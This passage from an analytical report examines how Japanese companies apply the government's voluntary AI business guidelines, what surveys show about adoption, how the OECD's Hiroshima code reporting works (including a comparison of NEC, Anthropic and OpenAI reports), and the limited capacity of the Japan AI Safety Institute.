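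The two also differ in legal basis. The Business Guidelines predate the AI Act by more than a year and do not depend on it. The Appropriateness Guidelines were issued under the Act, so the government could argue that a company that ignored them had breached its duty to cooperate under Article 7, though it could not penalize the company.

### Could a company tell that it had failed?

The Business Guidelines are voluntary, so strictly speaking a company cannot fail to comply with them. According to the draft user guide, common misunderstandings include the beliefs that compliance is an obligation and that a company should apply everything in the text as it stands.

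A company can still check whether it has done what the ministries recommend, and for some items the answer is clear. Hoshikawa, for example, can tell whether it informed applicants about the AI, named a responsible person and kept the vendor's documents.

The answer is much less clear for fairness. Suppose the quarterly test shows that the tool shortlists 30% of applicants under 40 and 22% of those over 50. The guidelines don't define a measure of bias or limit how large a gap may be. They ask the company to try to eliminate unfair bias, and to decide whether any unavoidable bias is acceptable with regard to human rights and cultural diversity. Under the text, Hoshikawa could defend either deciding that the gap is unfair and stopping use of the tool, or deciding that the gap reflects differences in recent experience and carrying on.

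Logs raise the same difficulty. The AI Guidelines for Business say a company should decide how often to log data and how long to keep the logs, considering that it may need them to find the cause of an accident. A company could delete its logs after a week and still claim to have considered this. Elsewhere, the guidelines limit requests to what is "reasonable" or "technically possible", or add "as necessary".

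This vagueness is reasonable because the same text applies to a bakery with a chatbot and to a manufacturer of autonomous robots, and a fixed testing interval would be wrong for most companies. But the ministries could still be precise about particular uses. For hiring software, they could recommend that companies voluntarily compare the results by age and sex before first use and once a year afterwards. The government has already written separate guidance for some users, including local governments and ministries that buy generative AI.

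The guidelines partly resemble a comply-or-explain rule. Under the accountability principle, companies should regularly tell the people and businesses affected how far they have put the principles into practice. The ministries don't specify a format, a deadline or a place to publish this information, so readers cannot easily compare companies' accounts. For example, two staffing companies could both truthfully report that they monitor their hiring tools for bias, even if one tests thousands of rankings every month and the other checks a handful once a year.

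## How many companies have put the guidelines into practice

None of the main surveys measures how many Japanese companies comply with the Business Guidelines. The closest figure comes from a questionnaire that the internal affairs ministry sent to members of five industry associations in autumn 2025. Of the 120 respondents, 46% said their department had used the guidelines in its work on AI governance. This use could range from mentioning the guidelines on a training slide to rewriting a test procedure. The five associations include one for deep learning and one for AI governance, so their members probably know more about AI than the average business.

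Other surveys measure how many companies use AI and how many have internal rules for it. Neither figure measures use of the Business Guidelines, because many companies use AI without a policy, and a company can write a policy without consulting the guidelines, for example by copying its parent company's.

### Use of AI

The official figures on companies' use of generative AI come from the internal affairs ministry's annual white papers. Cabinet Office slides from July 2026 show that 55.2% of Japanese companies used generative AI at work in 2024, up from 46.8% a year earlier. The 2024 share was above 90% in the United States, Germany and China. The Japanese figure rose to 86.4% in 2025, according to MLex's *Japan's AI adoption improves, but remains behind peers* (2026), a news report on the latest white paper.

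Two other surveys from 2026 found less than half that share. Teikoku Databank, a credit research company, put it at 34.5% in May, according to a summary in Washinmura's *34.5% of Companies Utilize Generative AI; High Effectiveness Realized, but Challenges Remain* (2026). The non-profit foundation JIPDEC put it at 36% in January for AI of any kind, in its *企業IT利活用動向調査2026 集計結果* (2026).

Much of the difference probably comes from definitions. JIPDEC counted only AI that a company had adopted as a standard tool. It excluded AI services that employees had signed up for themselves, and it counted trials separately. Including trials raises its figure to 58%. It would also have raised the white papers' 2023 figure to about 70%, according to the Jiji Press report *生成AI、企業の47%利用 欧米と開き* (2024).

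The results also depend on who responded. JIPDEC sought people with a role in IT strategy or security, at the level of team leader or above, and accepted one response per company. In the ministry's 2026 white paper, respondents described their employer's policy, so their answers reflect what they knew about it.

In JIPDEC's sample of 1,107 companies with at least 50 employees, the use of AI rises steadily with size.

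| Employees | Use AI as a standard tool | Running trials | Considering it or yet to start | Sell products or services built on AI (included in first column) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 or more | 46% | 24% | 27% | 11% |
| 1,000–4,999 | 43% | 23% | 33% | 8% |
| 300–999 | 33% | 24% | 39% | 4% |
| 50–299 | 24% | 19% | 50% | 3% |

A survey of the car, manufacturing, finance and retail industries, commissioned by the business software company Workday, had similar results. According to Access Partnership's *Bridging the AI Gap* (2025), 74% of large organisations considered themselves aware of AI's potential benefits, compared with 33% of small ones. Only 8% of all respondents had adopted AI at full scale. Workday has an interest in companies adopting more AI, but this is unlikely to have inflated the 8% figure, given how low it is.

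Companies mostly use AI to do existing work faster, according to the Information-technology Promotion Agency's *DX動向2026* (2026). The agency, the public body that houses J-AISI, ran the survey behind the report between April and June 2026.

### Internal AI policies

According to the 2026 white paper, 68.9% of Japanese companies had a policy on generative AI that allowed its use, up from 49.7% a year earlier. But "policy" here meant that the company intended to use generative AI, either actively or in limited areas, so a company that told its staff to use chatbots as much as possible, with no rules at all, would count.

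The figure is also hard to reconcile with the 86.4% of companies that the same white paper counts as using generative AI. Either many companies use it without having decided to, or respondents understood the two questions differently.

JIPDEC asked about governance directly, but only at the 399 companies that already used AI as a standard tool. Respondents chose the description closest to their own company:

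| Description | Share of the 399 companies |
|---|---|
| Each department decides for itself | 8.8% |
| Some departments have guidelines, but the company has no common policy | 15.3% |
| The company has a policy, guidelines or ethics code for all staff | 36.3% |
| A dedicated unit or committee manages AI risks and ethics | 22.1% |
| Top management regularly reviews and improves AI governance | 16.8% |
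| Don't know | 0.8% |

JIPDEC adds the three strongest answers together and concludes that about 75% of these companies have a certain level of governance. 入谷 (2026), an analyst at ITR, the research firm that helped with the survey, puts the figure at "about 70%" in *「企業IT利活用動向調査2026」から見る日本企業のDX、AI活用、ランサムウェア被害の実態*. 入谷 also warns that a written policy is not enough and that companies need to make their governance work. Both totals depend on the assumption that a company with a committee also has a policy, which is likely but was not checked in the question.

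The 75% applies only to roughly 300 companies, or 27% of JIPDEC's full sample. The share of the full sample with a policy is probably higher than these figures imply, because JIPDEC did not ask the other 708 companies. About 250 of those were running trials, and some must have written rules for them. Others may have a policy that bans AI.

JIPDEC split the governance answers by how deeply a company uses AI, and the differences are large. Top management regularly reviews AI governance at 54% of the companies that sell products or services built on AI, 14% of those that use AI throughout their own work, and 4% of those that use it only for particular tasks. JIPDEC did not publish the answers by company size, but large companies are over four times as likely as the smallest group to sell products or services built on AI, so they probably also have more governance. That inference combines two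 separate tables, and it is less certain because only 68 of the responding companies sell AI products.

Employees give a much less reassuring picture. NAVEX, a compliance software vendor, surveyed 500 business professionals in Japan for *What new survey data reveals about AI use in Japanese companies*. Only 32.8% said their employer had guidelines for using AI tools safely, while 37% said their employer had provided none and 30.2% did not know. Among managers, 40.7% knew of guidelines, compared with 29.4% of other staff. NAVEX sells to companies worried about their governance, and it does not say when it ran the survey or how it found respondents.

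The results from JIPDEC and NAVEX could still both be right, because the same company could count as a success in one survey and a failure in the other, depending on who answers. Hoshikawa, the invented staffing company, published an AI policy while its recruiters went on working as before. JIPDEC would reach someone like the legal manager, who would truthfully report a company-wide policy. If NAVEX reached a recruiter, he might truthfully answer that he didn't know whether any guidelines existed.

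### Use of the Business Guidelines

Only the internal affairs ministry's two surveys included questions specifically about the Business Guidelines. The ministry (総務省) tabulated the results of the first in *「AI事業者ガイドラインの普及・浸透及びAIガバナンスの取組状況等に関する実態把握調査」集計結果* (2024). For both surveys, associations passed a web questionnaire to their member companies.

| | October 2024 | October–November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
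| Associations | 3 | 5 |
| Replies | 80, from 70 companies | 120, from 112 companies |
| Department knows the guidelines | 79% | 81% |
| Company also shares or uses them throughout | 19% | 35% |
| Department has used them for AI governance | 40% | 46% |

Awareness of the guidelines was high from the start and barely changed, but about one in five replies came from a department that had not heard of them. The companies surveyed also had unusually close ties to the AI industry. In the first survey, 61% of replies came from IT and communications businesses. Awareness would probably be far lower among restaurants or building firms.

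The share of departments that had used the guidelines rose from 40% to 46%, an increase too small to mean much. Random samples of this size could easily differ by up to about 14 percentage points by chance, and these samples were not random.

The increase in company-wide sharing or use, from 19% to 35%, is harder to attribute to chance, but the ministry also added two associations to the 2025 survey, the AI Governance Association and the ITU Association of Japan. Suppose 80 of the 120 replies in 2025 came from the original three associations, and the rate among them was still 19%. About 15 of those 80 would then report company-wide sharing or use. For the overall figure to reach 35%, another 27 of the 40 new respondents, or about two-thirds, would have to report it too. That is quite possible, since one of the new associations is devoted to AI governance. The ministry could settle the matter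 by publishing the 2025 results for the original three associations alone.

The first survey best shows what "using" the guidelines meant. Respondents could pick several answers. Of the 32 who had used the guidelines, 24 had written or updated internal rules and 14 had circulated the guidelines as something staff should follow. Six had passed them on to group or partner companies, and one had cited them in an agreement with an outside party. The 24 that wrote or updated internal rules made up 30% of all 80 respondents, which is clear evidence of adoption.

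The checklist and worksheet, the two aids closest to daily work, had reached far fewer people. In 2024, 9% of respondents had used either one, 45% knew of them but had not used them, and 46% had never heard of them. One respondent complained of being unable to find them. Others wanted examples because they couldn't tell how much a company had to do before ticking "yes".

In the 2025 survey, some respondents described habits that would count as changed practice:

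- One department studies part of the guidelines together every quarter.
- Another company reads through them at the start of each development project.
- A third reviews its checklists and its governance structure whenever the ministries revise the text.
- A fourth has added points from the guidelines to the risk assessment in its information security system.

These examples are specific enough to be believable, but the ministry did not check them. It presents them as a selection and does not say how many respondents do anything similar.

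Comments from the first survey also show that companies can adopt the guidelines and then struggle to apply them. A self-described small company found it easy to tell all its staff about the guidelines but had not managed to build checks into its development process. At another, employees believed they had to satisfy every item. A third respondent said that following the guidelines made trial projects more expensive, with no benefit yet for the company or its customers.

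### What changes in daily work

The ministry has collected better evidence of practice than it has published. In both surveys, it asked respondents to name up to five of their main governance concerns and describe the measures they took against each. The published summaries rank the concerns but omit the measures.

In 2025, security received the most mentions (67), followed by false information (59) and privacy (48). Keeping a human involved in decisions for the sake of fairness received 18, bias in AI models 11, and explaining how the company follows the principles only 6. Companies may focus on security and privacy because security failures and leaks hurt the company itself, whereas a biased tool mainly hurts people outside it, such as job applicants. Another possible reason is that bias matters less to a company that uses AI mainly to summarise meetings.

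Only 2.6% of NAVEX's respondents said they had received specialised training in the safe use of AI, and 13.6% had received simple guidance from their employer. Yet 46.2% felt that they understood the risks. This gap is a reason not to rely on people's own assessment of what they know, though it does not prove overconfidence, because some people can learn about AI risks without a course.

Managers in that survey knew more about their employers' rules than other staff did, but also ignored them more often. Among managers, 36.7% had used AI for work without permission, compared with 15.8% of other staff. Managers' higher overall use of AI (59% against 36%) explains only part of the gap. If the figures are roughly right, telling people about a rule does not ensure that they follow it.

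The table sorts the main figures on rules and guidelines by level of evidence. It leaves out figures on AI use because they don't measure governance.

| Level | Finding | Share | Respondents | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness | Department knows the Business Guidelines | 81% | 120 replies from association members | Internal affairs ministry, 2025 |
| Awareness | Employee knows of the employer's AI guidelines | 33% | 500 business professionals | NAVEX |
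| Adoption | Company shares or uses the Business Guidelines throughout | 35% | 120 replies from association members | Internal affairs ministry, 2025 |
| Adoption | Respondent's organisation changed its rules in light of the Business Guidelines | 30% | 80 replies from association members | Internal affairs ministry, 2024 |
| Adoption | Company has at least a company-wide AI policy | 75% | 399 companies that use AI | JIPDEC |
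| Practice, by own account | Department has used the checklist or worksheet | 9% | 80 replies from association members | Internal affairs ministry, 2024 |
| Practice, by own account | Top management regularly reviews AI governance | 17% | 399 companies that use AI | JIPDEC |
| Practice, by own account | Company has at least three responsible-AI practices | 35% | Organisations in four industries | Access Partnership |
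| Practice, by own account | Employer has a clear approval process for AI, in operation | 10% | 500 business professionals | NAVEX |
| Outcome | Fewer leaks, unfair decisions or other harms | No figure | None | None |

The table omits the answer that a department "has used" the guidelines because it could count as either adoption or practice. Some practice figures are weaker evidence than they appear. For example, Access Partnership's 35% does not distinguish a company that tests its AI systems from one that has chosen three easier practices.

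JIPDEC asked companies about the business benefits of AI but not about its other results. For every type of work it listed, from customer service to accounting, more than 60% of the AI-using companies reported that AI had met or exceeded expectations. These answers don't show whether the AI treated people fairly, because a recruitment tool can meet a company's expectations and still unfairly reject older applicants.

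### Named companies

Companies publish little that lets outsiders judge how their AI governance works. Sony Group, for example, has AI governance staff. One of them sits on the council that approves changes to the Business Guidelines, according to the internal affairs ministry's list of members. This is good evidence that Sony knows the guidelines and has made somebody responsible for AI governance, but it doesn't show how many AI projects these staff review or whether they have ever stopped one. Sony is also a poor guide to how widely companies have adopted the guidelines, because it helps decide what goes into them.

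The company cases in the appendix to the guidelines, including those of NEC, SoftBank and IBM, are also of limited use as evidence of what most companies do. The accounts come from the companies themselves, and the internal affairs ministry has said it uses its surveys and interviews to find advanced examples for others to copy, so the cases show what a well-resourced company can do. Readers can still check that these companies have made public commitments and hold them to those commitments later.

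In the 2024 survey, one unnamed company said it had drawn up AI principles from the internal affairs ministry's older guidance, published them and written internal rules to match. It said it now assesses the risks of each AI system at the planning stage. Outsiders could verify the published principles if they knew the company's name, but they would need its files to confirm the risk assessments.

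### Weaknesses of the surveys

Companies that answer a survey on AI governance are probably more interested in the subject than those that ignore it. The internal affairs ministry does not report how many companies received its questionnaire, so readers cannot calculate the response rate. JUAS, an association of companies that use IT, does give these figures in its *企業IT動向調査報告書2026* (2026). It wrote to the heads of IT at 4,500 listed and comparable companies in autumn 2025 and received 957 usable replies, or 21.3%.

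A response rate this low leaves a lot of room for error. If half of the companies that replied to such a survey had an AI policy, the true share among all the companies surveyed could be anywhere from 11% (if none of the others had one) to 89% (if all of them did). Neither extreme is realistic, but the replies alone are not enough to determine the true share.

Small businesses are largely missing from the surveys. JIPDEC excluded companies with fewer than 50 employees, and only a quarter of the companies in JUAS's sample had fewer than 300. The ministry did not publish its results by company size. The surveys show that larger companies use more AI and suggest that they govern it more, but they contain almost no information about very small firms, such as a ten-person company that uses a chatbot to answer customers.

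Organisations can correct some of these problems when they look for them. The Information-technology Promotion Agency surveyed people who use AI at work in July 2025, noticed that too few respondents were in their twenties, and repeated the survey in March 2026 with 2,000 people spread evenly across age groups. It then found that users in their twenties considered explanations of risks such as misuse and security failures less important than older users did, for which the first sample would have been weak evidence. Because everyone surveyed already used AI, the results cannot provide an adoption rate.

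All of the governance figures rely on what respondents said about themselves or their employers. The ministry's figures are especially prone to overstatement because it was asking companies about its own guidelines, and a manager who has skimmed them once may prefer to say that the department has "used" them. The ministry could have roughly estimated how often this happens by asking even a small random sample of respondents for a copy of their internal rules.

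Only 0.8% of JIPDEC's respondents did not know how their company governed AI, whereas 30.2% of NAVEX's did not know whether guidelines existed. JIPDEC surveyed people with a role in IT strategy or security, who know what their company has decided. But they may also have helped write the policy, and so have a reason to think it works. Ordinary employees may never have seen the policy, but they know more about how they do their own work.

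The surveys also lack a baseline for AI governance from before April 2024, when the guidelines appeared. The white papers have earlier figures only for the use of AI. The ministry first asked about the guidelines six months after publication, when some companies had already changed their rules. JIPDEC surveyed 983 companies in January 2024, and its 2026 report compares many of its results with that survey, but it gives no earlier figures for AI governance.

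There is no baseline, so it is impossible to tell how many of today's policies would exist without the Business Guidelines. Some companies certainly started before the guidelines came out. In the ministry's first survey, 11% of respondents had used one of the older official documents on AI but not the Business Guidelines, and the unnamed company with published principles had also started from older guidance.

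JIPDEC did not ask about specific practices, such as when a company last tested an AI tool for bias. The ministry's respondents could mention such a test only in a free-text answer.

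## The Hiroshima code of conduct and its public reports

The surveys of Japanese companies are anonymous, so nobody can compare a company's answers with its conduct. The Hiroshima code makes some checking possible, because the OECD publishes organisations' questionnaire answers under their names. However, the organisations report on themselves, and the OECD does not check whether their answers are true.

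### The eleven actions

The table groups the code's eleven actions by purpose and keeps their original numbers.

| Purpose | What developers should do |
|---|---|
| Reduce risks | Assess and reduce risks throughout development, including before release (1); look for vulnerabilities and misuse after release (2); protect systems against cyberattacks, physical intrusion and insiders (6); control the data that goes in, and protect personal data and intellectual property (11) |
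| Inform others | Publish what a system can do, what it can't do and where people should not use it (3); share information and report incidents (4); adopt and disclose policies on governance and risk (5); help users recognise AI-generated content, for example with watermarks, where this is technically feasible (7) |
| Contribute to wider goals | Prioritise research on reducing risks (8); develop AI for problems such as climate change, health and education (9); help to write technical standards and adopt them where appropriate (10) |

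Japan's internal affairs ministry lists these actions in a June 2026 guide for companies, without a figure or deadline for any of them. Outsiders can check some of them online, such as whether a developer has published its risk policy. They cannot see a company's defences against insiders, and a full public description would help insiders get around them. Action 9 is probably the easiest to satisfy, because most large AI companies can point to a project in health or education.

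The ministry also cites a Canadian government toolkit that names three actions as especially hard for small companies: risk assessment before deployment, monitoring after deployment, and technical standards. The first two are the core of the code.

### The questionnaire and what the OECD checks

The G7 asked the OECD in 2024 to find a way to monitor whether organisations follow the code. Twenty organisations in ten countries tested a draft questionnaire that summer, according to the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process*. Companies also helped to design the questionnaire. In the University of Tokyo's *HAIP [Hiroshima AI Process] Handbook* (2026), the telecoms company NTT describes joining the OECD-led task force that worked on the design. It made sense to involve companies because they know what they can realistically disclose, but this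 also gave them a say in the questions they would later answer.

The first version, launched on 7 February 2025, had 39 questions in seven sections:

1. identifying and evaluating risks
2. managing risks and securing information
3. publishing information about advanced AI systems
4. governance and incidents
5. labelling AI-generated content
6. research on safety
7. benefits to society

Most questions were open-ended, and companies could answer at any length. One was how the organisation tests whether a model is fit to leave the development stage.

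An organisation can report if it is based in an OECD country, in a member country of the Global Partnership on AI, or in another jurisdiction that adheres to the OECD's recommendation on AI. The main outside assessment is *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), a joint study by the Brookings Institution and the Center for Democracy and Technology, two American research organisations. It identifies 13 countries, including Indonesia and the United Arab Emirates, whose governments support the Hiroshima process but whose companies may be unable to report.

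The OECD defines "advanced AI system" broadly, to include any machine-based system that infers from its inputs how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. The organizations that have reported include a preparatory school in South Korea, which has done so twice.

According to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, the OECD secretariat checks only that an organisation is based in an eligible jurisdiction, has answered every question and has provided working links. The organisation must attest that the information is accurate to the best of its knowledge. These checks would therefore not catch a false answer. The OECD warns that a listing is not an endorsement of a company's practices or a certification that it complies with the code. The lack of fact-checking would matter more if the reports gained legal weight, as Anthropic has proposed.

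The OECD can remove an organisation from its list of participants if the organisation gave inaccurate information, acted in a way that contradicts its report, or hasn't submitted a new report for more than a year. The first two grounds depend on someone else discovering the problem, such as a journalist, a customer or a former employee, but the OECD can establish the third from the report dates alone. By 30 November 2026, the latest reports from nine organisations were more than a year old, and all nine reports were still on the OECD's submissions page. The OECD may keep old reports online as an archive, but the page doesn't mark them as out of date.

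### Who has reported

Thirteen companies pledged to take part when the framework opened, according to Digital Policy Alert's *OECD launched framework to monitor application of the G7 Hiroshima AI Code*, an entry in a database of technology policy. Seven were Japanese: Fujitsu, KDDI, NEC, NTT, Preferred Networks, Rakuten and SoftBank. All thirteen went on to publish reports, twelve of them in April 2025 and Amazon at the end of October.

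Those twelve were among the 19 reports listed in the OECD's *A milestone in international AI transparency*, which announced the first publication. One more report followed in May, in time for the OECD's analysis that September. In November, reports from Hitachi and the AI company ABEJA brought the number of Japanese organisations taking part to nine. The last report of the first round came from the Indian company Infosys on 29 December.

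| Date | Organisations | Japanese | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 February 2025: launch | 13 pledges | 7 | Digital Policy Alert |
| April 2025: first publication | 19 reports | 7 | OECD |
| September 2025: OECD analysis | 20 reports | 7 | OECD |
| 29 December 2025: end of first round | 25 reports | 9 | OECD |
| 28 May 2026: launch of version 2.0 | 57 pledges | At least 7 | Internal affairs ministry |
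| 2 October 2026: first reports under version 2.0 | 31 reports | 7 | OECD |
| 30 November 2026 | 35 reports | 8 | OECD |

Companies have been slower to keep the pledges to report that they made in May 2026. When the OECD (2026) launched version 2.0, it named about 55 of the organisations that had pledged, but only about 20 of these had a new report online six months later. SoftBank, Preferred Networks and ABEJA were among those that had not yet reported. Companies can report at any time, so none had missed a deadline; 1 September 2026 was only the cut-off for inclusion in the OECD's next analysis.

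Of the 35 organisations that had reported under version 2.0, 16 had also taken part in the first round and 19 were new. Ten of the newcomers were French, including the Paris public transport operator RATP. No French organisation had reported in the first round, when Japan supplied more reports than any other country. France chaired the G7 in 2026 and hosted the launch of version 2.0, while Japan had started the process. Companies seem to report when their own government takes an interest, although the counts alone can't prove this. If so, Japan's good turnout is better evidence that its ministries can persuade large companies to disclose something than that the code itself appeals to them.

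Among the developers of the most capable models, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI reported in both rounds. Meta and xAI have never reported. In May 2026 the French developer Mistral pledged to report, but it had not done so by the end of November. Amazon has not renewed its 2025 report, and no company from China appears on the list. These absences limit the code's value as a safety measure, because a company that dislikes the questions can decline to answer them.

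### What the OECD found in the first reports

The OECD's *How are AI developers managing risks?* analyses the first 20 reports, and its *G7 AI transparency reporting* summarises the findings. The OECD found that organisations assess risk by combining measurements with expert judgement. Larger technology companies tend to use more advanced methods and to consider risks to society as a whole. Some developers of highly capable models have set capability thresholds that trigger additional safeguards.

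Many organisations reported red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. Several also used AI tools to test other AI systems, according to the OECD's *Shaping trustworthy AI*, an earlier article on the first 19 reports. A few had tried "purple teaming", in which attackers and defenders work together.

Content labelling was less developed. Most organisations told users that they were dealing with AI, through their terms of use or the design of the product. Watermarks and cryptographic signatures, which can identify AI-generated content after it has left the product, were mostly pilots at a few large companies. These tools are the harder half of action 7, and the more important one, because a disclaimer in a chatbot does not help someone who receives a fake video made with the same company's model.

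The OECD was more positive about how companies handle incidents. It found response plans, industry collaborations and "a greater willingness to share lessons from failures". The reports offer only limited support for this. Anthropic, for instance, cites an agreement among members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to share information about threats and vulnerabilities. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), part of the advocacy group's review of AI companies, found it unclear how members implement and use that agreement. Signing the agreement shows adoption, but evidence of practice would be something like a count of the warnings that members had sent one another.

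All of these findings describe what companies wrote, but the OECD sometimes claimed more than that. In a press release, the OECD (2025) said leading developers were "taking significant steps to make their systems more robust and secure", which it could not know from unverified questionnaires. The article summarising the analysis concludes that transparency "is becoming a norm", although only 20 organisations worldwide had reported at the time.

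### Three reports compared

The reports range from 9 to 60 pages. NEC, a Japanese technology company that mainly serves other businesses, published an 18-page report. Bogen and colleagues list Anthropic's report at 10 pages and OpenAI's at 30. The table compares the three companies' answers to the same questions in April 2025.

| Question | NEC's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) | Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) | OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) |
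|---|---|---|---|
| How does the company classify risks? | By how data flow through the system's life; major risks go on a company-wide list | Refers to its website | By type, likelihood and impact; models with "High" capability need safeguards before release |
| How does it test systems before they leave development? | Developers' own checks or penetration tests, depending on the security level | Refers to its website | Human and automated red teaming; over 100 outside testers for GPT-4o |
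| Who tests independently? | Security teams in the company or group that are separate from the project; an unnamed outside party for generative AI | Refers to its website | The US and UK AI safety institutes; the research organisations METR and Apollo |
| Does it reward people who report flaws? | No | Refers to its website | Yes, through a bug bounty |
| How does it reduce harmful bias? | Its own dataset for detecting bias, used before shipment; filters on outputs | Refers to its website | Filters on training data, red teaming, further training |

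Of the three reports, OpenAI's contains the most facts that outsiders could check. The company wrote that the testers of GPT-4o spoke 45 languages and came from 29 countries, and it linked to a longer account. It also described work by METR and Apollo, which could object if the description were wrong. Other passages are much vaguer. For example, OpenAI says it weighs risks against "defined risk thresholds" but does not give the thresholds in that answer.

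In 33 of its 39 answers to the questionnaire, Anthropic did little more than direct the reader to the Transparency Hub on its website. The hub and the documents linked from it may contain far more than a questionnaire could, but a website can change without notice, so a reader in 2027 may not be able to establish what Anthropic was telling people in April 2025. In one of its few direct answers, Anthropic said it publishes all the kinds of test results and risk assessments on the OECD's list. Anyone can check that claim against its documentation for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model it names.

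NEC answered nearly every question in its own words and gave some useful details. It scans internet-exposed servers for vulnerabilities four times a year and reviews its protective measures twice a year at a meeting on information security strategy. It also acknowledged that it has no reward programme for people who find flaws. It said that it informs the customers concerned about incidents, adding "Not publicly shared."

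Much of the rest is hard to check. NEC wrote that its detailed AI rules are confidential. It described some security tests as "mandated/recommended", so it is unclear whether a project team could skip them. When the OECD asked how NEC measures AI risks, the company named cybersecurity checklists and CVSS, a standard score for the severity of software flaws. Neither would show that a model invents facts or treats people unfairly. NEC also answered three questions, two about reducing risks and one about maximising benefits, with the same list of six research projects.

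Suppose Hoshikawa, the invented staffing company, wants a language model to rank job applications and consults the three reports to see which developer has dealt best with age bias. NEC's report mentions a dataset for detecting bias, but not whether it covers age or how the models scored. OpenAI's answer describes a process but gives no results, and Anthropic's refers to another page for the latest results. Hoshikawa would still have to ask all three companies for figures, though it would now know what to ask for.

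NEC discloses little publicly, partly because it sells to other businesses. The OECD found that such companies tend to disclose information through contracts instead. Customers like Hoshikawa may therefore get answers that the public does not. But the people whom such a system judges, including job applicants, are not parties to the contract.

### Outside assessments and the redesign

Bogen and colleagues read all 24 reports available by late November 2025, interviewed people who had designed or used the framework, and received 110 replies to a survey. They concluded that most answers were "high-level and difficult to verify". Companies rarely separated what they already did from what they planned or were piloting. They described red teaming but seldom gave error rates or test scores. Bogen and colleagues partly blame the questions, many of which asked whether a company did something but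 not how.

The reports were also hard to compare. Thirteen organisations described practices across the whole company, ten mixed these with details about particular models, and one focused on its models. About a third relied heavily on links. According to the study, among developers of foundation models, the general-purpose models on which others build, the companies under the most public scrutiny and with the most capacity to answer in detail sometimes gave less detail and relied on their own published documents. Anthropic's report fits this description well.

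Google, Microsoft and Amazon donate to Brookings, and one of the study's ten authors had moved to Amazon Web Services by the time it came out. The survey went out through LinkedIn, mailing lists and Slack channels, so it doesn't measure how well known the framework is in general. But the criticisms of the reports don't depend on the survey, and anyone can confirm them by reading a few of the reports.

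Civil society groups have raised the more basic objection that the commitments are voluntary. The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), an advocacy group that belongs to the process's own partner community, has urged the G7 to turn the principles into enforceable law. CAIDP's *Hiroshima AI Process* calls the reports a meaningful step but argues that voluntary commitments "will not provide the legal clarity needed to protect human rights".

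Version 2.0 dealt with several of the practical complaints. The OECD tested it with organisations from seven countries, then replaced the entirely open-ended format with a mix of multiple-choice and written answers. The new questionnaire covers AI agents and distinguishes developers of models, developers of applications and companies that deploy AI, so each can focus on the questions relevant to it. Bogen and colleagues had suggested a separate, lighter questionnaire for organisations with little capacity, to avoid lowering expectations for everyone else, but the OECD simplified the main one instead.

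Multiple-choice answers are easier to compare, and small companies can complete them faster. But they also make it easier to claim a practice without describing it. The reports' usefulness depends largely on how often companies add written explanations and whether those explanations include figures.

Bogen and colleagues had also asked for worked examples of good answers. The internal affairs ministry's guide partly meets this request for Japanese companies by explaining the purpose of each question and presenting common features and best practices from the first round. This should help newcomers, though some may copy NTT's or Fujitsu's wording without adopting the practices it describes.

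The redesign did not add verification. Bogen and colleagues wanted companies to state which parts of a report an independent auditor had reviewed, when, and with what findings. The OECD's announcement of version 2.0 mentions no such requirement, and the OECD still warns on its page of reports that it does not review or verify the content.

There is a reasonable argument for leaving verification out. Participants told the OECD that they strongly opposed any ranking of reports because it could put honest companies at a disadvantage and discourage companies from taking part. In a ranking, NEC would lose points for admitting that it has no reward programme and does not publicise incidents, and it might write a vaguer report next time. But if reports are not compared, companies with good practices gain little from reporting them. The OECD could avoid most of this difficulty by checking a few factual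 claims in each report, such as whether a named outside tester did the work, and publishing the results without a score.

### New practice or old?

Companies' first reports seem mostly to describe things they already did. They had 67 days between the launch and the first deadline, which is enough time to collect policies from several departments but rarely enough to introduce new ones. NEC relied repeatedly on its principles on AI and human rights, which date from April 2019, more than four years before the G7 agreed the code. OpenAI's best examples include its work with outside testers on GPT-4o and its August 2024 agreements with the American and British safety institutes. Both came after the code, but OpenAI does not credit the code with either.

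Companies occasionally describe a change in policy. NEC wrote that it had updated its policies on image generation, a new product, because the technology carried a higher risk of copyright infringement than text generation.

There is better evidence that writing the reports had an effect. Several participants told the OECD that it had clarified who was responsible for what and improved communication between technical, legal and executive teams. This is plausible, since someone has to put the same 39 questions to the security department and the lawyers and reconcile their answers. But the benefit is fairly small, and the evidence for it rests on the participants' own accounts. Bogen and colleagues surveyed organisations on whether completing the report had encouraged changes to internal policies, but did not publish a count of the answers.

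Even a real change in company practice might have a cause other than the code. In *A hint of an AI 'Brussels effect'?*, a commentary for the news service MLex, Hersey (2025) points out that the reporting companies emphasised EU legislation as an influence on how they govern AI.

After the second round, 16 organisations, six of them Japanese, have reported twice, so researchers can look for changes in their practices. For example, they could compare NEC's two reports to see whether it has started to reward people who find flaws. Some questions have changed, however, so a new answer may only reflect a new question. The OECD could make these comparisons much more informative by asking companies when and why they began each practice.

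## The Japan AI Safety Institute and what it has produced

In April 2026 the Cabinet Office (内閣府) concluded that J-AISI lacked the resources to evaluate AI or build its own tools for doing so, and had therefore produced only guides for companies. The finding appears in *AISI機能強化の方向性（案）* (2026), a set of slides on strengthening the institute. *Japan AI Safety Institute (AISI Japan)* (2026), an entry in the OECD's database of AI policies, describes J-AISI as dedicated to "evaluating, testing and improving" the safety of AI systems. A government institute with the resources to test AI models could check some of the claims that companies make in their Hiroshima reports.

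### Legal position, staff and money

The Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA), which METI and the Digital Agency oversee, hosts J-AISI, so the institute is not an independent agency. A council led by the Cabinet Office sets government policy for the institute, and a steering committee chaired by its director, Akiko Murakami, reviews its projects. Murakami is also group chief data officer of the insurer Sompo Holdings. According to J-AISI (2026), twelve ministries and agencies take part, as do five partner bodies: IPA, the research institute RIKEN, and the national institutes for informatics (NII), communications technology (NICT) and industrial science (AIST).

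J-AISI calls itself a "virtual organization" in its annual report, the *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026). It acknowledges that its many partners follow different rules for handling information, and that its layers of governance make it hard to respond quickly.

J-AISI's tasks do not give it the power to demand a model from a company or stop a release, though officials have since proposed a larger role for it in law.

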